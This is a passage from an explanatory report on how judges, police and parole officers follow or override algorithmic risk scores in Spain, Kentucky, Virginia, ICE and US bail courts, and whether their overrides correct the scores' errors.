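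Officers can overrule the score if the evidence points the other way, and they are trained to do so, but they rarely do. They accept the score about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star. A 2014 study found the same figure, according to reframe Tech, a German project on algorithms. If both figures are right, how often officers overruled the tool changed little in a decade.

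Many of the scores they accepted turned out to be too low. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8% of the women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk later reported being harmed again, as did 14% of those at low risk. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after VioGén assessed them. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, The New York Times found that 55 of the women had been scored as negligible or low risk.

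These deaths are a serious warning about the tool but weaker evidence about the officers, because they do not show whether an officer had grounds at the time to raise any of the 55 scores. The 98 cases are also all killings, so they leave out any woman who survived because an officer raised her score and she received extra protection. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, after questions about whether the system worked. All the acceptance figures above predate that change.

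Catalonia's prisons have used the second tool, RisCanvi, for about 15 years to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend after release. Justice professionals make the final parole decision and can depart from the tool's estimate, but their evaluation matches it in "the great majority" of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

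Martínez Cristóbal, a scholar at Universidad Rey Juan Carlos who has written about both tools, argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgment. A simple calculation gives this some support. If an official and a tool were each right in 70% of yes-or-no cases and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, so they would agree in only 58%. With agreement in 95% of cases, the two assessments are probably not independent.

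But there are less worrying reasons for that than automation bias. The official and the tool may be relying on the same facts. An officer's judgment can also affect the score itself. If the woman hesitates when asked about earlier threats, the officer's suspicion that she is in danger could affect what the officer types in. The officer would then have no reason to override a score that already included that suspicion.

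The research on RisCanvi is also fairly favorable to the tool. Castillo Ocaranza, who studies algorithmic fairness, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If that is right, professionals who defer to it probably give some inmates a more lenient assessment than they would have on their own. In Kentucky, the tool's advice was also more lenient than officials' usual practice, but judges mostly rejected it.

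RisCanvi still makes errors that a reviewer might catch. The audit firm Dribia, which had access to Catalan justice ministry data from 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But it found that the algorithm failed to recognize that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend, according to Euronews (2024). Prison staff know an inmate's age and record of violence in prison, so they could correct this mistake. We can't tell from a high overall rate of agreement whether they do, because the few disagreements might be these cases.

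Agreement rates also leave out cases with no valid score. Between 2017 and 2022, 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons. Of these, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet done one or because it was more than six months old, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year, but an update would not help prisoners who had not been assessed.

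### What an adherence rate can reveal

Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right, and two reviewers each override 20. The first reviewer is good at spotting errors, and 18 of the 20 recommendations this reviewer overrides are wrong. The second picks 20 at random.

| | Reviewer who spots errors | Reviewer who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 18 | 6 |
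| Right recommendations spoiled | 2 | 14 |
| Correct decisions after review | 86 | 62 |

A court that recorded only adherence would see no difference between these reviewers, even though one makes 24 more correct decisions than the other. With 20 overrides, the total could range from 50 correct decisions, if every override replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one, to 90, if every override corrected an error. A law that required reviewers to override at least 20% of recommendations could produce any of these results.

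The adherence rate limits how much difference review can make. With 95% adherence, the reviewer changes only five decisions in 100, so the number of correct decisions can rise or fall by at most five. Some of those five could be a matter of life and death in a domestic violence case, but for most people the tool is effectively making the decision. At Kentucky's lower adherence rate, the judges are effectively making most of the decisions.

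Very low adherence can even be evidence that a judge's review is making decisions less accurate. Overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them fix errors, so a judge who overrides two-thirds of the recommendations can improve on the tool only if more than a third of all its recommendations were wrong. In the example above, only 30 out of 100 were wrong, so a judge who overrode 67 would lower accuracy even after finding every error, because the other 37 overrides would replace correct recommendations.

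Probably fewer than a third of Kentucky's release recommendations were wrong, though nobody can measure the error rate exactly. According to KyPolicy's figures, most released defendants appeared in court even in the group at highest risk of missing it, and the release default covered people with lower scores. A judge who tolerates less risk than the legislature might still defend overriding so many recommendations, but not by claiming to correct errors in the score.

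Adherence also depends on how the recommendations are written. If Kentucky's legislature had chosen the cut-off of 4 that matched the judges' existing practice, adherence would almost certainly have been higher without any judge changing a decision. An agency that wanted to show that its staff followed the algorithm could likewise raise adherence by rewriting its recommendations to match what staff already did.

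A researcher has to know what happened in the cases where the two reviewers in the table overrode the algorithm to tell them apart. Angelova and colleagues developed a way to estimate this for bail judges and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

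## Why do judges follow some recommendations and reject others?

Judges can override a risk score without believing it is wrong. Some are reluctant to lock up a teenager whatever the forecast, some worry about who will take the blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and some barely look at the score. These reasons are a problem for laws on human review, which mostly assume that reviewers who disagree with an algorithm have found a mistake.

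### Aims that the score leaves out

The best evidence that judges pursue other aims comes from sentencing in Virginia. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and a new sentencing commission built a risk score to select them. The score ranks people by how likely they are to be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. Courts across the state began using it in July 2002 for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses who had no violent convictions and who otherwise faced jail or prison under the sentencing guidelines.

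A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheet after conviction. If the total fell below a cut-off, they checked a box on the cover sheet labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". The judge could reject the recommendation or divert the defendant, which meant probation or, for someone facing more than a year in prison, possibly a shorter jail term.

To see how judges responded to these recommendations, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those who scored just above it. The two groups had almost the same predicted risk and similar records, but only the group below the cut-off had the box checked, so a sudden change in sentences at the cut-off must come mainly from the recommendation. In the article's 2019 draft, defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points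 less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published version has a very similar estimate for sentence length, equal to about 1.75 months.

The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it in only 44% of cases, according to the draft. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) gives nearly the same figure for Virginia, where judges followed 43% of recommendations to divert and overrode the other 57%. They also diverted 27% of defendants whose box was blank.

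Age explains part of this pattern. Being under 30 added 13 points to the Virginia score, while having five or more earlier adult incarcerations added 9. Young people reoffend more, so the weight makes sense as a prediction. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because immature people are less to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin describe this conflict in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*. Youth raises a defendant's risk and lowers the defendant's culpability, but the score counts only the risk.

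Stevenson and Doleac estimated that after courts adopted the score, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. When they simulated judges following every recommendation, the relative rise was 15 points. Part of the wider gap in the simulation comes from older defendants being diverted from incarceration, since few young defendants score low enough to qualify. The published appendix repeats the simulation with other assumptions.

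| Version | Who counts as young | Actual relative rise in incarceration | Simulated rise with full adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 draft | Under 23 | 4 points | 15 points |
| Published appendix, alternative tests | Under 23 | 4 to 5 points | 8 to 16 points |
| Published appendix, wider definition | Under 30 | 3.5 points | 9 points |

The 15-point figure is near the top of the published range, so a safer summary is that full adherence would have widened the age gap two to four times as much as actual practice did. Even the lowest simulation supports the main finding that judges used their discretion to protect young defendants from much of the score's effect.

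Judges might instead appear lenient toward the young, without having any view about youth, because they give criminal records more weight than the formula does. When a 20-year-old and a 45-year-old have the same score, the younger one has points for age where the older one has points for a criminal record. The appendix partly addresses this possibility by comparing defendants who had the same score and the same guidelines sentence, accounting for which judge heard the case. Those under 23 still received sentences nearly a quarter shorter. The guidelines sentence already reflects much of the criminal record, so a preference for leniency toward the young probably explains at least some of the difference.

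Virginia's judges may also have had good reason to give the score little weight. Its AUC was 0.579, below the range for pretrial tools, partly because the score covers a group of fairly similar people. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine learning model that used many more facts about each defendant, and its AUC was still only 0.591. Because prediction is this hard, judges lose little accuracy when they show mercy.

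Judges also don't make all of these choices. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and many plea agreements fix the sentence in advance. The judge has to approve the agreement, but some of the leniency toward young defendants must have started with prosecutors.

The published article is suitably cautious in calling the pattern of overrides "suggestive of alternative objectives". It concludes that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much weight judges should give to blame relative to risk, which improving the score could not settle.

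Interviews with bail judges show how hard it can be to separate their values from their predictions. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One, whom the article calls Judge Garcia, described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score rested on a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a man with a low score who was charged with battery involving a gun with an extended magazine, a type of weapon the judge had called a "killing machine". The tool did not account for weapons, so Judge Garcia might have spotted a real gap in the prediction, or might have been reacting to how serious the charge sounded. Esthappan leans toward the second explanation and argues that many judges used their moral views of particular charges to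 decide when a score was legitimate.

Whether a reviewer's decision is proper depends on which aims the law allows the reviewer to pursue. Sentencing law lets a judge consider how much a young person deserves punishment. Bail law has a narrower purpose, to bring people back to court and protect the public, though Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges are reluctant to jail the young there too. Mercy toward a young defendant could therefore be a proper use of discretion at sentencing but a departure from the law at a bail hearing. If a legislature tested its reviewers only on how well they predicted reoffending, it would count every merciful decision followed by a new crime as a failure of review. Even Colorado's detailed definition of meaningful human review doesn't settle what the reviewer should try to achieve.

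### Cover for a risky decision

A recommendation to release might make judges more lenient by letting them share the blame if the defendant commits a crime. In Kentucky, they would share it with the legislature.

This idea is usually hard to test because courts tend to introduce a score and its recommendations together. If decisions then change, judges may have learned something about risk or may feel safer following official advice. Albright could separate these effects because Kentucky introduced the two at different times. The twelve-question score was already in use in March 2011, but the release recommendations began only that June. A judge could hear "moderate" about two identical defendants, one in May and one in July, but only the July score would come with a legal default of release without money bail.

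Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out the minor offenses for which the 2011 bill directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests.

The first comparison uses a method called difference-in-differences. Albright measured how much lenient bail, meaning release without money bail, increased among low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got the new recommendation. Albright then subtracted any change among high-risk defendants, who did not get it. If crowded jails had made judges more lenient toward everyone that summer, both groups would show the change, and the subtraction would remove it. The remaining increase was 15 percentage points, about half of the starting level of 31%.

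High-risk defendants differ from the others in many ways, so Albright also looked only at cases near 14 points, the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Defendants just below it were more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it, by 6.5 percentage points before June 2011 and 12.7 afterward. Judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and the high group had more prior felony convictions. The labels and the difference in records were the same in both periods, so the extra 6.2 percentage points should come from the recommendation.

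The new law also made the risk level a required part of the phone call, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time, which could also have affected their decisions. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that boundary changed judges' decisions by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation raised the share of defendants who got lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so this is the 30% to 40% increase that Albright reports for marginal cases.

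The most persuasive check uses the easiest cases. About 7% of defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and scored zero, with no missed court dates, no convictions and no pending cases. Any judge could tell they were low risk. Yet the share of this group given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%, once judges received the recommendation. The judges probably learned little about these defendants' risk from the label "low".

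Albright explains the results with a model of what mistakes cost the judge. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant will miss court or be rearrested after release without money bail, and *B* the blame the judge would face for it. Let *d* be the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of having jailed someone. The judge sets money bail when

*m* × *B* > *d* × *J*.

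A recommendation to release doesn't change the prediction *m*, but it lowers *B* because the judge can attribute the decision to the legislature. For example, a hypothetical defendant might have a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail. If *B* is 30 and *J* is 10, the left side is 6 and the right side is 5, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts *B* to 20, the left side falls to 4 and the judge releases the defendant.

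The experiment is strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. It is weaker evidence that blame explains the effect, because Albright did not measure how much blame judges expected. The recommendation was part of a statute, and some judges may simply have obeyed it. Others may have accepted the legislature's view of how much risk to tolerate, or found it easier to follow the default than to give a reason for departing from it. Any of these would increase lenient bail without changing judges' predictions of risk.

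The later history of the reform doesn't settle the question either. By 2016, Kentucky's judges had gone back to many of their old habits. If the statute had permanently reduced the blame judges faced for releasing people, its effect should have lasted. Judges may have found that pointing to the legislature protected them from blame less than they had hoped, or they may just have stopped paying attention to a law that nobody enforced.

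Some judges describe using scores to protect themselves. In one county that Esthappan studied, judges spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making any decision that might appear in it the next day. Judge Hall admitted citing the score "as a justification" when a victim wanted a defendant locked up and the judge did not. In hearings that Esthappan observed, judges opened by announcing that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When the score was inconvenient, they said they were ruling "despite" it and gave a brief moral reason. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores when this was politically useful and ignored them when it was not. Interviews in four courts cannot show how common this is, but judges have little reason to invent such an unflattering account.

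The effects of a second Virginia tool are hard to explain without something like blame. Since 2001, the state has scored people convicted of sex offenses. A high score raises the maximum sentence in the guidelines, and no score lowers the recommendation. Defendants just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it, according to Stevenson and Doleac's draft. Overall, though, the tool apparently made judges more lenient. After it was introduced, sentences for rape fell by about 24%, and the chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points.

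Stevenson and Doleac call their explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a criminal featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. Once the tool was introduced, a judge who gave a light sentence for a sex offense could cite a low score as a second opinion if the person offended again. Several judges told the researchers that this mattered. It seems less likely that the tool taught judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, because it only ranked offenders against each other and gave no reoffending rates. Sex offenses made up just 3% of the sample, so the finding rests on a small group.

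Unlike judges, immigration officers answer to supervisors. U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. The tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until June 5, 2017, when ICE removed the option of recommending release. Hausman compared decisions shortly before and after that date and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%.

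While the tool could still recommend release, officers rejected that advice more than half the time but almost never rejected advice to detain. After ICE removed the release recommendation, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers became only slightly more likely to disagree. When they did order a release, their supervisors overruled them more often than before. ICE also changed the risk scores at the same time, so, as Hausman acknowledges, the data cannot show how much of the fall came from removing the recommendation alone. Kentucky's data are better for isolating the effect of a recommendation.

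In both Virginia and ICE, officials rejected lenient advice much more often than harsh advice, as they would if they mainly feared blame for releasing someone. Spain's police are harder to explain this way. They accept about 95% of VioGén's scores, including many low ones, although an officer who underestimates the danger to a woman may face terrible consequences. Fear of blame could still explain their behavior if an official score protects a police officer better than it protects a judge. But if researchers can choose the amount of protection afterwards to fit the result, the theory could explain any result. A proper test would measure the blame that officials expect with and without a recommendation.

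Even so, the Kentucky and ICE results raise a serious difficulty for review requirements. A reviewer who agrees with a recommendation because it provides cover may not have checked it. ICE officers made the decisions and had the same formal power to release people both before and after June 5, 2017, so the agency would have satisfied a simple rule against fully automated decisions in both periods. Yet it made a major change in detention policy by editing its software to give different advice.

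### Scores that hardly matter to the judge

Most judges in Pennsylvania ignore the state's sentencing instrument, and neither mercy nor fear explains why. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials there and found that judges mostly considered the instrument useless, largely because of how the courts were organized. Years of public criticism had led the state's sentencing commission to alter the instrument before judges received it, and the final version mainly advised them to get more information about certain defendants. This advice often made no difference because counties had their own customs about when to order a background report before sentencing. Officials had also communicated poorly with judges about the tool.

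Pruss's account is convincing about Pennsylvania, but that state's tool was unusually weak. Virginia had used its tool in sentencing for well over a decade when law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan surveyed the state's judges for *Judging Risk*. Only half said they always or almost always considered the score, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Virginia Judges, 1; Artificial Intelligence, 0*, a blog post on the research. Another 38% said they relied primarily on judicial experience, and one judge remarked, "I also don't go to psychics."

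Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) reports that only 29% of the judges called themselves "very familiar" with the tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. Virginia publishes its instrument and does not use proprietary software, according to *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature* about the same research, so secrecy does not explain the judges' unfamiliarity. Some of the state's judges had no training in using the scores, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit.

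Judges who don't know how a score was calculated can end up acting against their own values. For example, a judge who believes in leniency for the young may see a high score for a 19-year-old with a short record. If the judge knows how many points came from age, they can discount them. Otherwise, they may assume the score reflects something worse and give a longer sentence, unintentionally counting youth against the defendant. Stevenson and Slobogin warn about this mistake. Publishing the formula does little to prevent it if the judge hasn't read it.

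Surveys may overstate how often judges follow these tools' recommendations. Esthappan cites a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues (2019) in which 79% of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations of a pretrial tool. In Kentucky, court records show that judges followed the release default in less than a third of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable because the survey covered other places, but a court that wants to know its adherence rate should count decisions instead of asking judges.

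In some cases, the judge had no risk score to consider. Court staff completed the nonviolent risk worksheet for only about 70% of the Virginia defendants who appeared eligible. Stevenson and Doleac attribute part of the gap to limits in their data, but the sentencing commission's staff told them that courts were more likely to skip the worksheet when a plea agreement had already fixed the sentence. Filling in a form about risk must have seemed pointless in those cases.

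Other judges may consider the score, agree with it and still be unable to act on it. Research by Garrett and colleagues suggests that Virginia judges were more likely to divert low-risk defendants when their county had an alternative such as mental health treatment. A bail judge in Esthappan's study, Judge Davis, complained of having no mental health clinic and nowhere to send homeless defendants, and reported using punitive conditions more often as a result. The records do not show whether a judge departed from a recommendation for this reason or out of contempt for the algorithm. Money for a clinic might help Judge Davis, but better training in risk assessment would not.

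Virginia's procedure made it easy for judges to ignore the risk tool's recommendations. Judges there must justify in writing any departure from the sentencing guidelines, but the tool only added diversion to the sentences the guidelines allowed. A judge who ignored a recommendation for diversion and imposed the ordinary jail term was still within the guidelines and did not have to explain the decision. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

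The legal tests for human review can fail to distinguish a judge who ignores a risk score from one who evaluates it independently. Staff who have never opened the file containing a score clearly do not "draw strongly" on it, in the words of the SCHUFA ruling, but they could catch its errors only by luck. Colorado's requirement that reviewers have information about the system addresses this problem better, but the Virginia survey suggests that people can have such information available and still know little of it.

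A judge's time may matter as much as the judge's attitude. Judge Brown told Esthappan that after seeing a high score, the judge would normally search the file for the reason. But on a day when the judge had run into court unprepared, the score was most useful because there was no time to read anything else. Other judges also said they relied on scores when they were short of time and information, even if they doubted the scores' accuracy. Some hearings in these courts lasted only 30 seconds. If Judge Brown is typical, reviewers who are legally required to check a score but have only two minutes to do it will defer to it more than reviewers who have time to read the file.

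## When judges override a score, do they correct its mistakes?

Overrides correct some of a score's mistakes, but in the study by Angelova and colleagues, 90% of judges introduced more mistakes than they corrected and so did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. The researchers had to estimate how people in jail would have behaved if released, because court records cannot show this.

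### The missing outcomes

When a judge jails a defendant whom the tool recommended releasing, nobody can check whether the detention was necessary, because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. Studying only the people who were released does not solve the problem. If few of the low-scoring defendants whom judges released were arrested again, the score may have been right about all low-scoring defendants, or the judges may have identified the dangerous ones and kept them in jail.

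Angelova and colleagues tried the two most extreme assumptions about the missing outcomes, that every jailed defendant would have got into trouble if released and that none would have. Between these extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. Without a way to narrow that range, we can't tell from the court records whether most judges did better or worse than the algorithm.

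Judges also differ in how much risk they will accept, so a fair test has to separate their skill at prediction from their strictness. A judge who jails more people might have fewer arrests among those released without being any better at prediction.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

The researchers do this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm).

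*M*(judge) is the rate of pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, among the people the judge released. *M*(algorithm) is what that rate would have been if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive ΔM means the judge's choices were less accurate than the algorithm's. A judge who follows the score's ranking but jails more people than the tool recommends has a ΔM of zero.

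A judge releases 80 of 100 hypothetical defendants. The algorithm would also have released 80, but the two lists differ by ten people.

| Group | People | Misconduct if released | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 70 | 9 | Court records |
| Only the judge releases | 10 | 3 | Court records |
| Only the algorithm releases | 10 | 1 | Estimate |
| Judge and algorithm both jail | 10 | Unknown | Not needed |

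Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 committed misconduct, so *M*(judge) is 15%. The algorithm would also release 80 people, but the records cover only the 70 whom the judge released too, and nine of those committed misconduct. If we knew nothing about the other ten, the algorithm's total could be from 9 to 19 and *M*(algorithm) from 11% to 24%, so the judge might be better or worse than the algorithm.

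Other judges' cases can supply the missing information. If cases are assigned more or less at random, every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and lenient judges release many of the people whom a stricter colleague would have jailed. Suppose judges who release 80% of the low-scoring group see a misconduct rate of 12.1%, and those who release 90% see 12.3%. If that trend continues, a judge who releases the whole group would see a rate of 12.5%, or 10 people out of 80. Court records already account for nine of them, which leaves one among the ten people the original judge jailed.

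ΔM is therefore 15% minus 12.5%, or 2.5 percentage points. The judge departed from the algorithm in 20 cases. In eight of them the judge corrected a mistake, by jailing one person who would have committed misconduct and freeing seven people who did not. In the other 12 the judge introduced a mistake, by needlessly jailing nine people and freeing three who committed misconduct.

### Results from one city

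Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool gave each defendant two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on new arrest risk, about 16% of defendants, and release for everybody else, often with regular check-ins.

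Judges there work rotating shifts in a court that never closes, so the judge a defendant gets depends largely on the time of arrest. Within a given shift, the researchers found no sign that judges got different kinds of defendants. The law also lets these judges consider only facts about a defendant that bear on the risk of misconduct, so they have less room than Virginia's sentencing judges to pursue goals other than preventing misconduct.

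The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. Because release recommendations were far more common, this meant that in every 100 cases, judges jailed about ten people whom the tool recommended releasing and released about nine whom it recommended jailing. The overrides therefore changed which defendants were released but had little effect on the total. Judges released 83% of defendants, and the tool had recommended releasing about 84%.

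On average, judges released riskier people than the algorithm would have. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm's ranking would have prevented about 300 instances of misconduct a year without jailing any more people.

They also compared the judges with a lottery that released the same number of defendants at random. Nearly 70% of the judges did worse than the lottery, but that figure is much less certain than the 90% who did worse than the algorithm. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%, compared with about 78% to 100% for the algorithm comparison. These numbers come from Angelova and colleagues' 2023 working paper. The headline results are the same in the version that the *Review of Economic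 Studies* published in 2025.

The differences between judges don't seem to be due to luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges are too rough to identify with confidence the six or so judges in the successful 10%.

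### What the better judges did differently

Because of that uncertainty, the researchers classified judges by probability, calling a judge "high-skill" if the chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This standard is generous, and the group is probably larger than the 10% of judges who actually beat the algorithm. Even so, misconduct was 1.5 points lower under the high-skill group than under the algorithm. Under the remaining judges, it was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm.

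The high-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar scores. To find out why their results differed, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the facts that the tool used. The two models performed about equally well, and slightly worse than the tool. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their decisions, and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The models mainly lacked information that the judges had and the tool didn't, so the two groups of judges probably differed in how they used that information.

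The files suggest how this happened. Low-skill judges were less willing than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, even though those factors did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the more skilled ones tended to give more weight to a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances.

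The two groups also seem to have reacted differently to shocking cases. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant accused of committing a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Such crimes are rare, and a different judge usually made the decision to release that person, so the case is almost no guide to the risk that the next defendants pose. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges cut their release rate by an average of 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges showed no detectable change. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research, shows the low-skill judges' release rate down by about 12 percentage points at its lowest, two shifts after the case.

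Across all the judges, the extra people detained after such a case were mainly those whom the tool recommended releasing. Misconduct among the people released barely changed, so the judges apparently didn't get better at identifying dangerous people. The estimates for the two groups are imprecise, though, so the difference between them is only suggestive.

Police work was the only part of the judges' backgrounds clearly related to their performance. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. That estimate has a wide margin of error, and the researchers tested several characteristics, so this one could have stood out by chance. Years of experience and a law degree made no detectable difference, which is discouraging for any law that relies on a reviewer's general qualifications.

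High-skill judges also set different conditions of release. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to require money bail, and more likely to order pretrial supervision (13 percentage points), drug or alcohol conditions (9) or no contact with a victim (7). The researchers suggest that these judges were responding to defendants' underlying needs.

If so, some of their success may come from choosing release conditions well rather than from predicting misconduct. Supervision or treatment might keep a defendant from missing court. A judge who was good at choosing conditions would then have a lower misconduct rate than the algorithm even when releasing exactly the same people. The ΔM method can't separate these two skills, because it rests on the assumption that conditions don't affect whether a released defendant commits misconduct. Either skill would be useful in a judge, but only better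 prediction would show that the judge was catching the score's mistakes.

### Judges' prediction errors in New York

Earlier research had suggested that bail judges predict poorly. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine learning algorithm on bail cases and compared it with judges' actual decisions in New York City. Their simulation suggested that releasing people according to the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8% without changing the number in jail, or cut the jail population by 42% without increasing crime.

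Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as useful information, as the low-skill judges in the mid-Atlantic city also seem to have done. But New York's judges were not reviewing this algorithm's output, so the result is about their judgment in general, not their overrides. When Angelova and colleagues compared the mid-Atlantic city's judges with a similar machine learning model instead of the city's simpler score, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90% to 95%.

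One objection to comparisons like these is that a judge who disagrees with an algorithm may have information it lacks, or may care about something it leaves out. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, finds that a researcher can never rule out both explanations without further assumptions. If a judge may care about every fact in the file, some set of values will justify any pattern of decisions. Any pattern can also be justified if the researcher assumes nothing about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, because the judge could have had private information about them.

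Rambachan therefore assumes that only certain facts, such as race and age, can affect how much a judge minds jailing or releasing someone, and that other facts, such as earlier missed court dates, can matter only because they help to predict behavior. Rambachan also assumes that New York's judges receive cases nearly at random, so lenient judges' cases set an upper limit on how often people jailed by stricter judges would have missed court if released.

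A mistake then shows up as a misranking. For example, among young defendants of the same race, a judge might release people from a group that misses court 30% of the time but jail people from another group. Lenient judges' cases show that at most 20% of the jailed people would have missed court. Neither private information nor any of the permitted values could justify both decisions.

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applies this test to the city's 25 busiest judges, who handled 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. At least 20% of these judges made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. This minimum rose to as much as 32%, depending on which facts the researchers assumed judges could care about. When they counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, it was 64%.

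These figures are much lower than 90% mainly because the test is harder to fail. A judge can predict less accurately than a score without making any mistake that Rambachan could prove. The 20% is a minimum, so some of the other 80% may also predict poorly.

The most serious mistakes all involved defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. The judges who made them did not distinguish enough between these two groups. Rambachan and Ludwig's test could not prove any mistakes in the middle of the range, where the decision would seem hardest.

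Judges who make clear mistakes in some cases may still be worth keeping in others. In a 2022 draft of the article, Rambachan simulated replacing the judges who made mistakes with an algorithm. He measured results by combining the number of missed court dates with the number of people in jail, using cautious assumptions about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. When the algorithm decided only the cases at the two extremes of predicted risk, results were at least as good as the judges' own and up to 20% better. When it decided every case, results could be as much as 25% worse, depending on how bad the court considered needless detention.

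Poor prediction also affects parole decisions. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) estimates that New York's parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without increasing arrests.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Results for parole officers look more favorable to human review. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people paroled from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. The state recommended a supervision level for each person based on a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 meant high, and 9 or 10 meant specialized. Officers could choose a stricter or looser level than recommended.

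The researchers focused on 8,352 people whose scores were right next to a cut-off, where a small difference in risk changes the recommendation. They counted any new arrest within three years as a failure.

| Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years | Difference from following the score, in the study's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the score | 6,157 | 62% | |
| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% | 5.2 to 8.0 points lower |
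| Looser supervision | 941 | 63% | None detectable |

Taken at face value, this is good review, because officers added supervision where it helped and removed it where it wasn't needed.

Officers chose whose supervision level to change, so the people they chose could differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, but their main calculation compares people whose level an officer changed with people whose level stayed the same, rather than comparing officers. It adjusts for recorded differences between the two groups.

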